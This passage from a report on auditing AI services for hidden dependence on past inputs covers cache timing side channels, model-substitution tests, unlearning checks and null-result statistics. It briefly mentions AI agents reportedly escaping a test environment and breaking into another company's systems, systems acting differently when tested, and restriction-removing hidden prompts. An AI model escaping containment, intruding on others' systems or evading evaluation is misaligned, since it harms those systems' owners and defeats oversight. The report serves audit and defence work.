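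Outsiders can't exclude vectors in a commercial product, but they can compare two groups of matched accounts. They send a remark to one group and later delete it, and never send it to the other. They then send both groups the same messages and ask the same question. Because the system writes replies and summaries separately for each account, the comparison also covers any copies of the remark in that text. It doesn't cover changes to the model's weights if the company has since trained it on the conversation, which need separate tests.

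With an ordinary fact, the auditor would need about 4,500 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 15 in 96 against 13 in 96. A random code requires far fewer accounts. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that hides a random code in a user's message, deletes it and then tries to extract it. As with an invented name in a replay, one exact match after deletion is strong evidence that a copy survived. But a random code can't reveal the problem in *MemCut*, because no other message implies the code. To test for that problem, the auditor needs a realistic fact with supporting clues elsewhere in the conversation, and many more accounts.

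## Detecting caches, model changes and retraining on past inputs

An answer can depend on earlier requests even when the new request includes no earlier conversation and the account has no stored memory. The service may reuse work it did for a recent prompt, or the company may have trained the model on what users wrote. A change of model can be mistaken for dependence on earlier requests.

### Documented and tested statelessness

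Researchers usually rely on a service's documentation when they assume that each request starts afresh. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) planned 45,600 calls to 38 models to test whether an irrelevant passage in an economics problem leads them to wrong answers. He describes the calls as independent, with "no shared state". The passage lowered the share of correct answers by about 12 percentage points.

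Leftover state would bias that figure only if it affected problems with the passage differently from problems without it, for example because one version always came second. It is a bigger threat to another of Akimitsu's measures, which is how stable a model's answer is over five repetitions. If a service stored its first answer and returned it four more times, any model would look perfectly consistent. The average scores were between 0.86 and 0.88 out of 1, so this can't have happened every time.

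An auditor can test statelessness with a few hundred requests. The auditor writes a fixed probe, such as "Suggest a name for a bakery", and two other requests, one full of nautical language and one about tax law. In each round, the auditor flips a coin to choose one of the two, sends it, and then sends the probe as a separate request. A scorer who doesn't know which request preceded each probe counts the nautical names, and a randomisation test gives the p-value. With 100 probes after each kind of request, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nautical names from 10% to 25%. The auditor can also send the first request from one account and the probe from another to test whether one customer's requests affect another's outputs.

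A fixed probe doesn't work for response times, because after the first round the service may have cached the probe itself.

### Timing a cache

Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it converts the prompt into vectors. Many services keep these vectors for a while and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to look for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their test works as follows:

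1. One user, the "victim", sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as one token.
2. Another user, the "attacker", sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The attacker asks for a one-token answer and records how long it takes.
3. For comparison, the researchers time a new random prompt of the same length. The probability that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is below $10^{-25}$, so this one can't match anything in the cache.
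4. The researchers collect 250 times of each kind, in random order.

They compare the two sets with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time $t$, the test takes the share of matching prompts answered within $t$ and subtracts the same share for new prompts. The statistic is the largest difference:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{match}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right].$$

Suppose 70% of matching prompts and 30% of new ones get an answer within 0.4 seconds, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. Then $D = 0.4$. With 250 response times for each kind of prompt, the p-value is about $e^{-250 D^2}$, or $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of $10^{-8}$, which requires a $D$ of about 0.27 with this many samples, and made the threshold stricter when they tried several settings.

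They ran the test at four levels to find out who shares a cache, and moved to the next level only after a positive result. First, the same user sent an identical prompt again. Next, the same user sent the same prompt with a different ending. Then the victim and attacker were different users in one organisation, and finally they belonged to different organisations.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7 of them, including OpenAI, unconnected customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. For two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the researchers found that only customers within the same organisation shared a cache. This matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works. After the researchers reported their results, at least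 five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

The test can miss a cache. The embedding services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure gave a significant result only when the victim sent each prompt 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services distribute requests at random among servers with separate caches. At DeepSeek, response times showed no significant difference, even though the count of cached tokens in each response confirmed that the researchers were getting cached results.

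Repeating a measurement with the same prompt doesn't help much, because the attacker's first request may have put that prompt in the cache. Every trial therefore needs a new prompt.

### When the time changes but the text doesn't

A prompt cache can make the response time depend on another customer's earlier prompt without changing the answer. In the usual chat models, the vectors computed for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for the start of a prompt are the same whatever follows. Reusing them from the cache therefore gives the same answer as computing them again. An auditor who scores only the text will correctly find that it doesn't depend on the earlier prompt, but will miss that prompt's causal effect on the response time.

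Reuse may not be exact. When Gu and colleagues sent OpenAI's embedding model the same text repeatedly, the fast responses differed from the usual ones by about 0.0001 or less in each number. They suspect that the cache stores its vectors at lower precision. A difference that small could presumably change a chatbot's next word only when two words were almost equally likely.

A cache that stores whole answers can return the same text to a second request without running the model again, so the auditor should also check whether answers repeat word for word more often than they would by chance.

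### Caches behind a gateway

A provider's documentation covers only requests that reach the provider, but many developers send theirs through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one such intermediary, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. The test alternated prompts that matched earlier ones with new prompts, so that a network slowdown would affect both, and also recorded how many cached tokens each response reported.

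When he called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in November and December 2025, he found no sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter's default route, he found some at all three:

| Provider, through OpenRouter | p-value for response times | Reported reuse between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 0.0017 | 100% of requests |
| Fireworks | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ | No report |
| OpenAI | 0.61 | 4.8% of requests |

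With the same threshold of $10^{-8}$, timing alone would have revealed only the sharing at Fireworks. OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

Akimitsu sent every call through OpenRouter, so "no shared state" may not be literally true of his experiment. This probably didn't affect his accuracy results, because reusing a prompt's vectors shouldn't change the answer. It would be a bigger concern for someone using the same calls to compare the models' speed.

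Reported token counts are more sensitive than timing, but a count of zero is ambiguous. The two customers may have separate caches, or the first prompt may never have entered the cache, or the second request may have gone to a different server. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, add controls that rule out some of these explanations. Each trial has four requests from two customers, Alice and Bob:

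| Request | Cached tokens if they share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new, long prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | Many | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | Many | Many |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

Alice's second request checks that the cache is working. If it also shows zero cached tokens, the trial gives no information about isolation. Bob's unrelated prompt checks that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every prompt.

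Sun and colleagues found that one account could read another's cache entries for 12 of 28 model labels on OpenRouter, so the problem had not gone away by August 2026. They warn that a result applies only to the route, period and direction tested. A retry may go through a different provider account, and one account may be able to read another's entries even when the other can't read its entries.

### A model change that looks like memory

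Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 questions after casual conversations in the morning, and the same 100 after formal conversations in the afternoon. The share of formal answers rises from 40% to 60%, with a p-value of about 0.005. If the company replaced the model at noon, the new model may be more formal, and the earlier conversations may have had no effect.

Randomising the order prevents this mistake, but some comparisons have a fixed order, such as an account's answers before and after the user deletes a memory. In those cases the auditor has to check separately whether the model changed.

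Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, offer a way to do this for models whose weights are public. They compare the service with a genuine copy on the auditor's own computer:

1. Send the service an ordinary prompt and save its answer.
2. Have the local copy answer the same prompt 100 times.
3. Score all 101 answers by how unexpected their words are. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
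4. Calculate $r$, the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random.
5. Repeat for 100 prompts.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the values of $r$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

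Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_k$ is the $k$-th smallest value of $r$. For four prompts with values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic is 0.61. This is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45, so the service's answers are suspiciously unusual for the genuine model. Four values evenly spaced between 0 and 1 would give 0.02.

To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden prompt designed to remove the model's restrictions. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight. With 8-bit compression, it was only 0.13 for a Llama model and 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, for the two others.

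A significant difference doesn't necessarily mean that the provider has substituted another model. A rival test that compares answers character by character flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

### Control probes

Outside auditors have no reference copy of OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, so they have to compare each service with its own earlier answers. Throughout the audit, they send a fixed set of control questions without any history, mixed in with the main requests. If the control answers change when the main answers do, the cause is probably a change in the service rather than the history.

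In the example of the morning and afternoon questions, formal answers to the control probes might rise from 41% to 59%. Subtracting that 18-point rise from the original 20 points leaves 2 points. But with 100 answers in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the auditor needs far more answers to both the original questions and the control probes to rule out a moderate effect of history.

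Control probes are less useful if the company releases a new version to some accounts before others. Spreading the probes over several accounts helps.

A provider might also choose the model according to the user's history, as Zhu and colleagues allow in their description of a dishonest provider. Past inputs would then affect the answer through the change of model, and an experiment that randomised the history would correctly count this effect as causal dependence.

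### Thinking of a number

A service might also store information during a conversation without showing it in the visible transcript. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this by telling 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. After the reply "Got it!", they asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each number from 1 to 10 200 times, using a separate conversation for every question.

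If a model has picked a number and answers honestly, "yes" is the right answer to exactly one of the ten questions. Over many conversations, the rates must therefore add up to 1, however much the model favours some numbers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1.$$

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models responded that they had a number, but then rejected nearly every possible number. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reached 0.64, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, reached 0.21.

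A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has kept a number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. A chatbot that always says yes to 7 and no to everything else would have a sum of exactly 1 without having chosen a number in advance. With less random sampling, that version of GPT-4o behaved much like this, with a yes rate of 82% for 7 and a sum of 0.84.

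These failures are unsurprising for a stateless interface. When the question arrives, the model receives only the transcript, and the transcript contains no number.

In a second experiment, the models had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model never having chosen an object. But in a control where they named the object for the model at every step, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games, so most of the contradictions may come from poor comparisons instead.

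Reasoning models did much better at a number trick in which the model is asked to think of four numbers, shuffle and discard them as instructed, and finally give two numbers that should match. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, whereas no version of GPT-4o succeeded in more than 4 without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues point out that the hidden reasoning serves as a scratchpad. A model can generate the four numbers in its last turn and work through the whole trick there, so its success doesn't show that it kept anything from one turn to the next.

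The newest OpenAI models in the study date from April 2025, so the study doesn't show how 2026 models would do. But the service's design may matter more than the model's age. If a model writes "I'll take 4" in its hidden reasoning and the service returns that reasoning to it with the next question, the choice can last. Huang and colleagues regard this as a way around the problem because the number is still written down, but to an outside auditor the number is hidden state like any other.

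An auditor could test for a lasting choice by letting the service write its own "Got it!" and then, if the interface allows branching, asking each of the ten questions separately from that point. A lasting choice would produce exactly one yes per conversation, for different numbers in different conversations. The auditor would then resend only the visible transcript and repeat the questions. If the pattern disappeared, the service must have kept information that wasn't in the transcript.

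### Testing whether training data left a trace

Retraining can carry past inputs into a model's weights. If a company later has to remove some of those inputs, it may use machine unlearning, which alters the existing model instead of training a new one. An auditor's test should depend on whether the company removed particular records, such as one person's chats, or a kind of information, such as everyone's location.

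Ideally, a test of how a training record affects a model would compare that model with one never trained on the record, but outsiders can't train one. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) lists some alternatives. Membership inference looks for signs in a model's outputs that a given record was in its training data. Another method plants special data before training so that auditors can later check whether the company removed it.

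A chatbot's users could adapt the second method. Suppose an auditor invents 100 facts about imaginary people, picks 50 at random, and mentions only those in chats that the company may use for training. After the next model appears, the auditor asks about all 100 from new accounts. The 50 unsent facts show how often the model is right by chance. If it answers correctly about 6 of the facts from the chats and none of the others, the two-sided p-value is about 0.027. To test deletion, the auditor could ask the company to remove a random half of the chats, then compare the model's answers about the two halves. Neither test has much chance of success unless the auditor repeats each fact many times, since a model may not memorise something it encountered once.

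### CAFÉ and the causal graph

CAFÉ tests whether a company has removed the influence of a feature, meaning a kind of information. In an example from Mazhar and Galhotra, a lender's model predicts defaults from income, credit score, location and commuting distance. The lender then forbids the use of location and retrains the model without it. Location can still affect the prediction through commuting distance, which usually changes when people move house.

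The test needs only the model's predictions, a causal graph and some ordinary data:

1. Take a real applicant and choose two locations.
2. For each location, recalculate every input that location affects, here the commute, and leave the others alone.
3. Ask the model for a prediction in both cases and take the difference.
4. Average the size of the difference over many applicants.

In symbols, the remaining influence is

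$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|M(x_j^{(1)}) - M(x_j^{(0)})\right|,$$

where $M$ is the model's prediction and $x_j^{(0)}$ and $x_j^{(1)}$ are the two versions of applicant $j$. CAFÉ learns from the data how commutes depend on location and keeps each person's deviation from the pattern. Someone whose commute is 4 km longer than expected at one address will also have one 4 km longer than expected at the other.

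Suppose the predicted risk is 12% at the first address and 17% at the second, but stays at 12% if the auditor changes the location and keeps the commute fixed. The direct effect of location is then zero and the total effect is 5 percentage points. A test that changed only the location would wrongly pass the model.

The causal graph is a set of arrows that determines which inputs the test recalculates. The auditor has to declare it, because predictions and past data alone can't establish it. Income and location may be correlated because moving changes people's income, or because education affects both. If the auditor wrongly draws an arrow from location to income, the test will change income whenever it changes location, and will flag a model for using income legitimately. If the auditor leaves out the only arrow through which location still has an effect, the test will miss that effect. Some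 arrows are easy to justify, such as one from location to commuting distance when the lender calculates that distance from location.

Mazhar and Galhotra tried CAFÉ on simulated data from two standard causal networks. In each, 60 models still depended on the forbidden feature after unlearning and 15 did not. CAFÉ flagged every model that still depended on the feature and none of the others. Tests that changed only the feature itself missed every model retrained without its column, although 84% of the feature's influence remained in one network and 93% in the other. In US census data, CAFÉ estimated that a model for predicting income kept 94% of the influence of sex after it was retrained without the sex column. Another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife, which reveals the person's sex.

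The results were much worse when the graph was wrong. A single false arrow to an input that the clean models used made CAFÉ flag 93% of those models in one network and 80% in the other. Mazhar and Galhotra consider this a safe error because it leads to a review rather than hiding a failure. That is reasonable for a first screening, but a regulator couldn't penalise a company on this evidence without checking the arrows.

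Opposite effects can also hide each other. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026), education seemed to have little influence on a model that used drug consumption data, because it lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it by nearly as much through extraversion. Measuring each path separately revealed both effects.

CAFÉ would be difficult to apply to a chatbot. Its strictest setting treats any difference between predictions as influence, so random variation in the chatbot's answers would make even a system with no such influence fail unless the auditor allowed for a baseline level of noise. Text also has no columns to edit, so to change where a person lives in a long conversation, the auditor would have to decide which remarks about weather, shops and neighbours should change too. Mazhar and Galhotra leave that problem open.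 Even a successful test would show how the finished model responds to a person's location, not whether it had learned anything from that person's old chats. Planted facts would test that more directly.

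## What a null result rules out

An auditor might plant 50 invented facts in chats with a service and find that its next model repeats none of them. The company may have left those chats out of training, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising the facts. Every test that finds no dependence on past inputs is ambiguous in this way. The auditor can rule out only the effects that the test would have detected.

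### Not detected or shown to be small

Suppose a remark raises the chance of a meatless plan from 30% to 40%, and the auditor compares 50 runs with the remark and 50 without. The test's power, or its chance of a significant result when the effect is real, is only about 18%. A report of "no significant dependence" would therefore be very weak evidence that the remark has no effect. Raising the power to 80% takes about 350 runs of each kind.

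A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows which effects a null result rules out. Suppose 31% of plans are meatless with the remark and 30% without. With 100 runs of each kind, the 90% interval for the difference is about −10 to +12 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, it is −2.4 to +4.4. Neither result is significant, but only the second rules out large effects.

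An auditor can use an equivalence test to decide whether the effect is too small to matter. Before the audit, the auditor chooses a margin, say 5 points, below which they would ignore an effect. The null hypothesis is then that the remark raises or lowers the rate by at least 5 points. The auditor rejects it at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5, as it does with 1,000 runs of each kind. This avoids Cen and Alur's objection that significance can't confirm a null hypothesis, because the auditor starts by presuming that the system does depend on the remark.

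Equivalence tests require many runs. Even if the remark has no effect, the auditor needs about 1,400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The auditor must choose the margin by judging how much harm an effect of that size could do. Five points may be acceptable when the remark is about a dinner preference but far too much when it is about an allergy.

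Zhao applies similar reasoning to failure rates, using a hypothetical chatbot for billing disputes. The buyer accepts the chatbot only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its serious failure rate is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the buyer doesn't accept the chatbot, although its true failure rate may well be below 2.5%.

Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the quantity the auditor measured. A log audit measures predictive dependence, which can be zero even when past inputs determine every answer.

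### The rule of three

Some effects are unmistakable when they occur, such as a random code from one conversation turning up in another. If the auditor draws 300 situations independently and sees no such effect, the result limits how common the effect can be. When it occurs in a share $p$ of situations, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$, and

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p = 0.0099.$$

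If an auditor samples about 300 situations and finds no effect in any of them, then with 95% confidence the effect occurs in at most about 1% of the situations from which the auditor sampled. For a sample of $n$ situations, the bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators use it to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant had.

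*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events. In an AI audit, if the scorer notices only half of the effects, the bound doubles to 2%. You can't apply the rule directly to meal plans, because you can't tell from one meatless plan whether the remark caused it. The bound is also weaker for a subgroup. If 60 of the 300 conversations were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish conversations is about 5%.

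Dependence between trials can weaken the bound much further. Suppose the auditor creates ten accounts, mentions a code in each, and asks 30 questions per account. If the system either stores the code and reveals it in every answer or never stores it, the 300 answers count as only ten independent trials, and the 95% bound rises from 1% to 26%. Weaker dependence between answers from the same account would give a bound between these two values.

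The auditor can't tell from the results which bound applies, because 300 answers without the code look the same in either case. Asking one question in each of 300 accounts avoids the problem, as long as the accounts don't share a state that affects the answers.

### Rare triggers

A bound of 1% does not rule out rare effects. Suppose the auditor tries random earlier sentences, and one sentence in a million changes the later answer. The chance that 300 tries include such a sentence is 0.03%, so a null result is almost certain. The bound is then ten thousand times the true rate.

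Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. To encounter a trigger of frequency $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\eta$, an auditor who samples at random needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. For a one-in-a-million trigger and a 95% chance, that is 3 million queries, or about 35 days at one per second. Dependence on history makes such rare triggers easy to produce. If an effect requires two earlier sentences, and each occurs independently in one conversation in a thousand, only one conversation in a million contains both.

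A trigger that is rare in testing may be common for some users. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that developers test mostly on dry roads and sell to someone who lives in a snowy area. Suppose a trigger always makes a harmless answer harmful, and appears in half of one user's conversations but only one test input in a million. Srivastava's theorem implies that after 300 random tests, no method can guarantee an average error below about 12.5 percentage points when estimating this user's risk.

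Other rare triggers hardly matter to any one user. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. But if a large service receives a billion messages a day, a sentence that appears in one in a million of them would arrive about 1,000 times a day.

Auditors who suspect that remarks about health have lasting effects can test hundreds of them directly instead of searching at random. Zhao distinguishes such fault-finding from tests that estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. One audit can do both if the auditor knows how much each kind of input was oversampled and reweights the results. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of input that the auditor never tried.

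Someone can deliberately build in a dependence that no feasible black-box search will find. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Long delays

A finite test can't rule out an effect that appears only after more steps than the auditor observed. Suppose two otherwise identical chatbots differ in that one never uses old remarks and the other starts using them after 100 conversations. In an audit that stops after 50 conversations, both produce the same results with the same probabilities, so the auditor can't distinguish them even with a million accounts.

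The medical guide's other question about a report of no events is how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. An audit report should likewise give its horizon, for example "no effect above 5 points within 50 conversations". It should also give the elapsed time, since 50 conversations in one afternoon might all happen before a nightly memory update. Effects of retraining may not appear until the company releases its next model.

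Ruling out longer delays requires an assumption about the system, such as a limit on how long carryover lasts. Evidence for that assumption can come from outside the test. If inspectors confirm that a service erases all user data after 30 days and never trains on it, an audit that lasts somewhat longer than 30 days can cover most of the routes by which past inputs could affect outputs.

### The dispute over black-box access

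Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base their case partly on these limits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They want auditors to have white-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal activations, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, training data and deployment details. Cathy O'Neil, whose company performs black-box audits, answered five of their objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

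Casper and colleagues argue that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. Finite queries therefore can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. O'Neil replies that she doesn't have to guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how the system treated actual people. Historical data does improve coverage when testing for dependence on past inputs, since a log of a billion messages contains histories that no auditor would think of, in realistic proportions. But the auditor would still have to find the one sentence that affects the output, and separate its effect from differences between the people who wrote it and those who didn't. Historical data also can't rule out effects of histories that haven't occurred yet.

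Another objection is that black-box results can mislead, because they depend on the chosen queries and developers can adjust a system to pass known tests. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a set of discrimination tests. Consistency is hard to establish when an answer can depend on months of past inputs. O'Neil partly addresses this in a reply to a reader by recommending constant monitoring, because systems change in unexpected ways.

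Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately and offers little help with repairs. O'Neil accepts both points but says that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where, and that auditors who also do repairs would have a conflict of interest. This division of labour makes sense for a biased hiring tool but works less well for a deletion request, because a deleted fact might survive in a stored note, a summary or the model's weights. To judge whether the company has complied, the auditor may need to know which of these still holds the fact.

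Repeatedly replaying a conversation with and without a change to one turn measures the causal effect of that change. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods fail to identify which input features caused an output, and O'Neil agrees, dismissing explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense. Both claims are too strong for past inputs. The warning from Casper and colleagues better fits attribution scores that come from a different model.

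Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum because it produces evidence attributable to the system itself. The same training data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so inspecting them can't establish how the finished model behaves. The argument also holds for dependence on past inputs. For example, the tests of OpenRouter found shared caches that OpenAI's documentation alone wouldn't have revealed. But the evidence is attributable only to the version and state that the auditor tested.

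Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues call queries useful, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mostly on how much access beyond queries an auditor should routinely get.

Casper and colleagues describe one way internal access could strengthen a null result. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot panders to users who have said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activations which one the user said, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of similar answers to the two groups. However, a model that has just read the remark will usually represent it somewhere, whether or not it affects the answer, so the test would seldom give this result while the remark is still in the conversation.

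### How much does access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many layers of the audited model the auditor could access, how many queries it got, and how large it was.

More queries improved estimates of the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups more than greater access did. With larger auditor networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But an auditor who saw only yes/no predictions did no better than chance at detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different query, however many queries the auditor had.

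The third task was to detect lies by four language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 of auditors with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. However, auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

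None of these tasks tested dependence on past inputs. The average effect of a remark is the difference between two averages of outputs, so extra runs would probably help more in measuring it than access to the model's internals. Internal access may be more useful for finding rare triggers, but the poor results on new kinds of lies suggest that a detector trained on known triggers could easily miss others.

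### What each kind of access would add

Several kinds of help short of the model's weights would make null results about past inputs much stronger.

Complete logs would show what the model received. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a company that deploys someone else's model can typically obtain, including system prompts, stored documents that the system retrieves, and records of the tools an agent used. If the complete prompt behind an answer contained neither the user's old remark nor anything derived from it, stored memory didn't affect that answer by adding text to the prompt. One such record can be more conclusive than hundreds of runs, but it doesn't exclude other ways the remark could have affected the answer, such as retraining or a choice of model based on the user's profile.

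If the auditor could reset an account to a saved state before every trial, one trial couldn't affect the next. The auditor could also send two different remarks from the same saved state. The result would apply only to the saved states used, so the auditor should use many of them.

Fixed random seeds would make the service repeat its random draws, greatly reducing the noise. Suppose a remark changes the answer to a yes/no question in 1% of draws, always from no to yes, so that the share of yes answers rises from 30% to 31%. Without fixed seeds, the auditor needs about 33,000 runs with the remark and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With fixed seeds, 300 pairs of runs, each with and without the remark, have a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer. The gain is smaller for long texts, because a trivial change in the prompt can alter one early word and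 everything after it.

Frozen model versions would let the auditor collect results over months without mixing different systems. Without them, a test with millions of queries may be impractical. Zhao recommends specifying, for every reliability claim, which version it covers and which changes require a new assessment, including changes to filters, caching and the system prompt. These could still change if only the weights were frozen.

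Rate limits can restrict even ordinary queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends at least black-box access with permissive rate limits, and deeper access for audits that must provide more assurance.

### What auditors can demand by law

The most important change in late 2026 concerns ChatGPT in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these include independent audits and access to data for two groups of researchers:

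- Vetted researchers can request data for studies of systemic risks and of OpenAI's measures against them.
- Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This presumably excludes private conversations.

It is still unclear whether the obligations cover the chat function or only web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess chat as a "related system". The Commission will be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Researchers have rights only to data, so a researcher who wants a state reset, a fixed seed or a frozen version will probably still need OpenAI's cooperation.

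The EU's AI Act won't fill the gap soon. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition is so narrow that it didn't cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days at its offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they lacked even the access to it that Cen and Alur consider the minimum.
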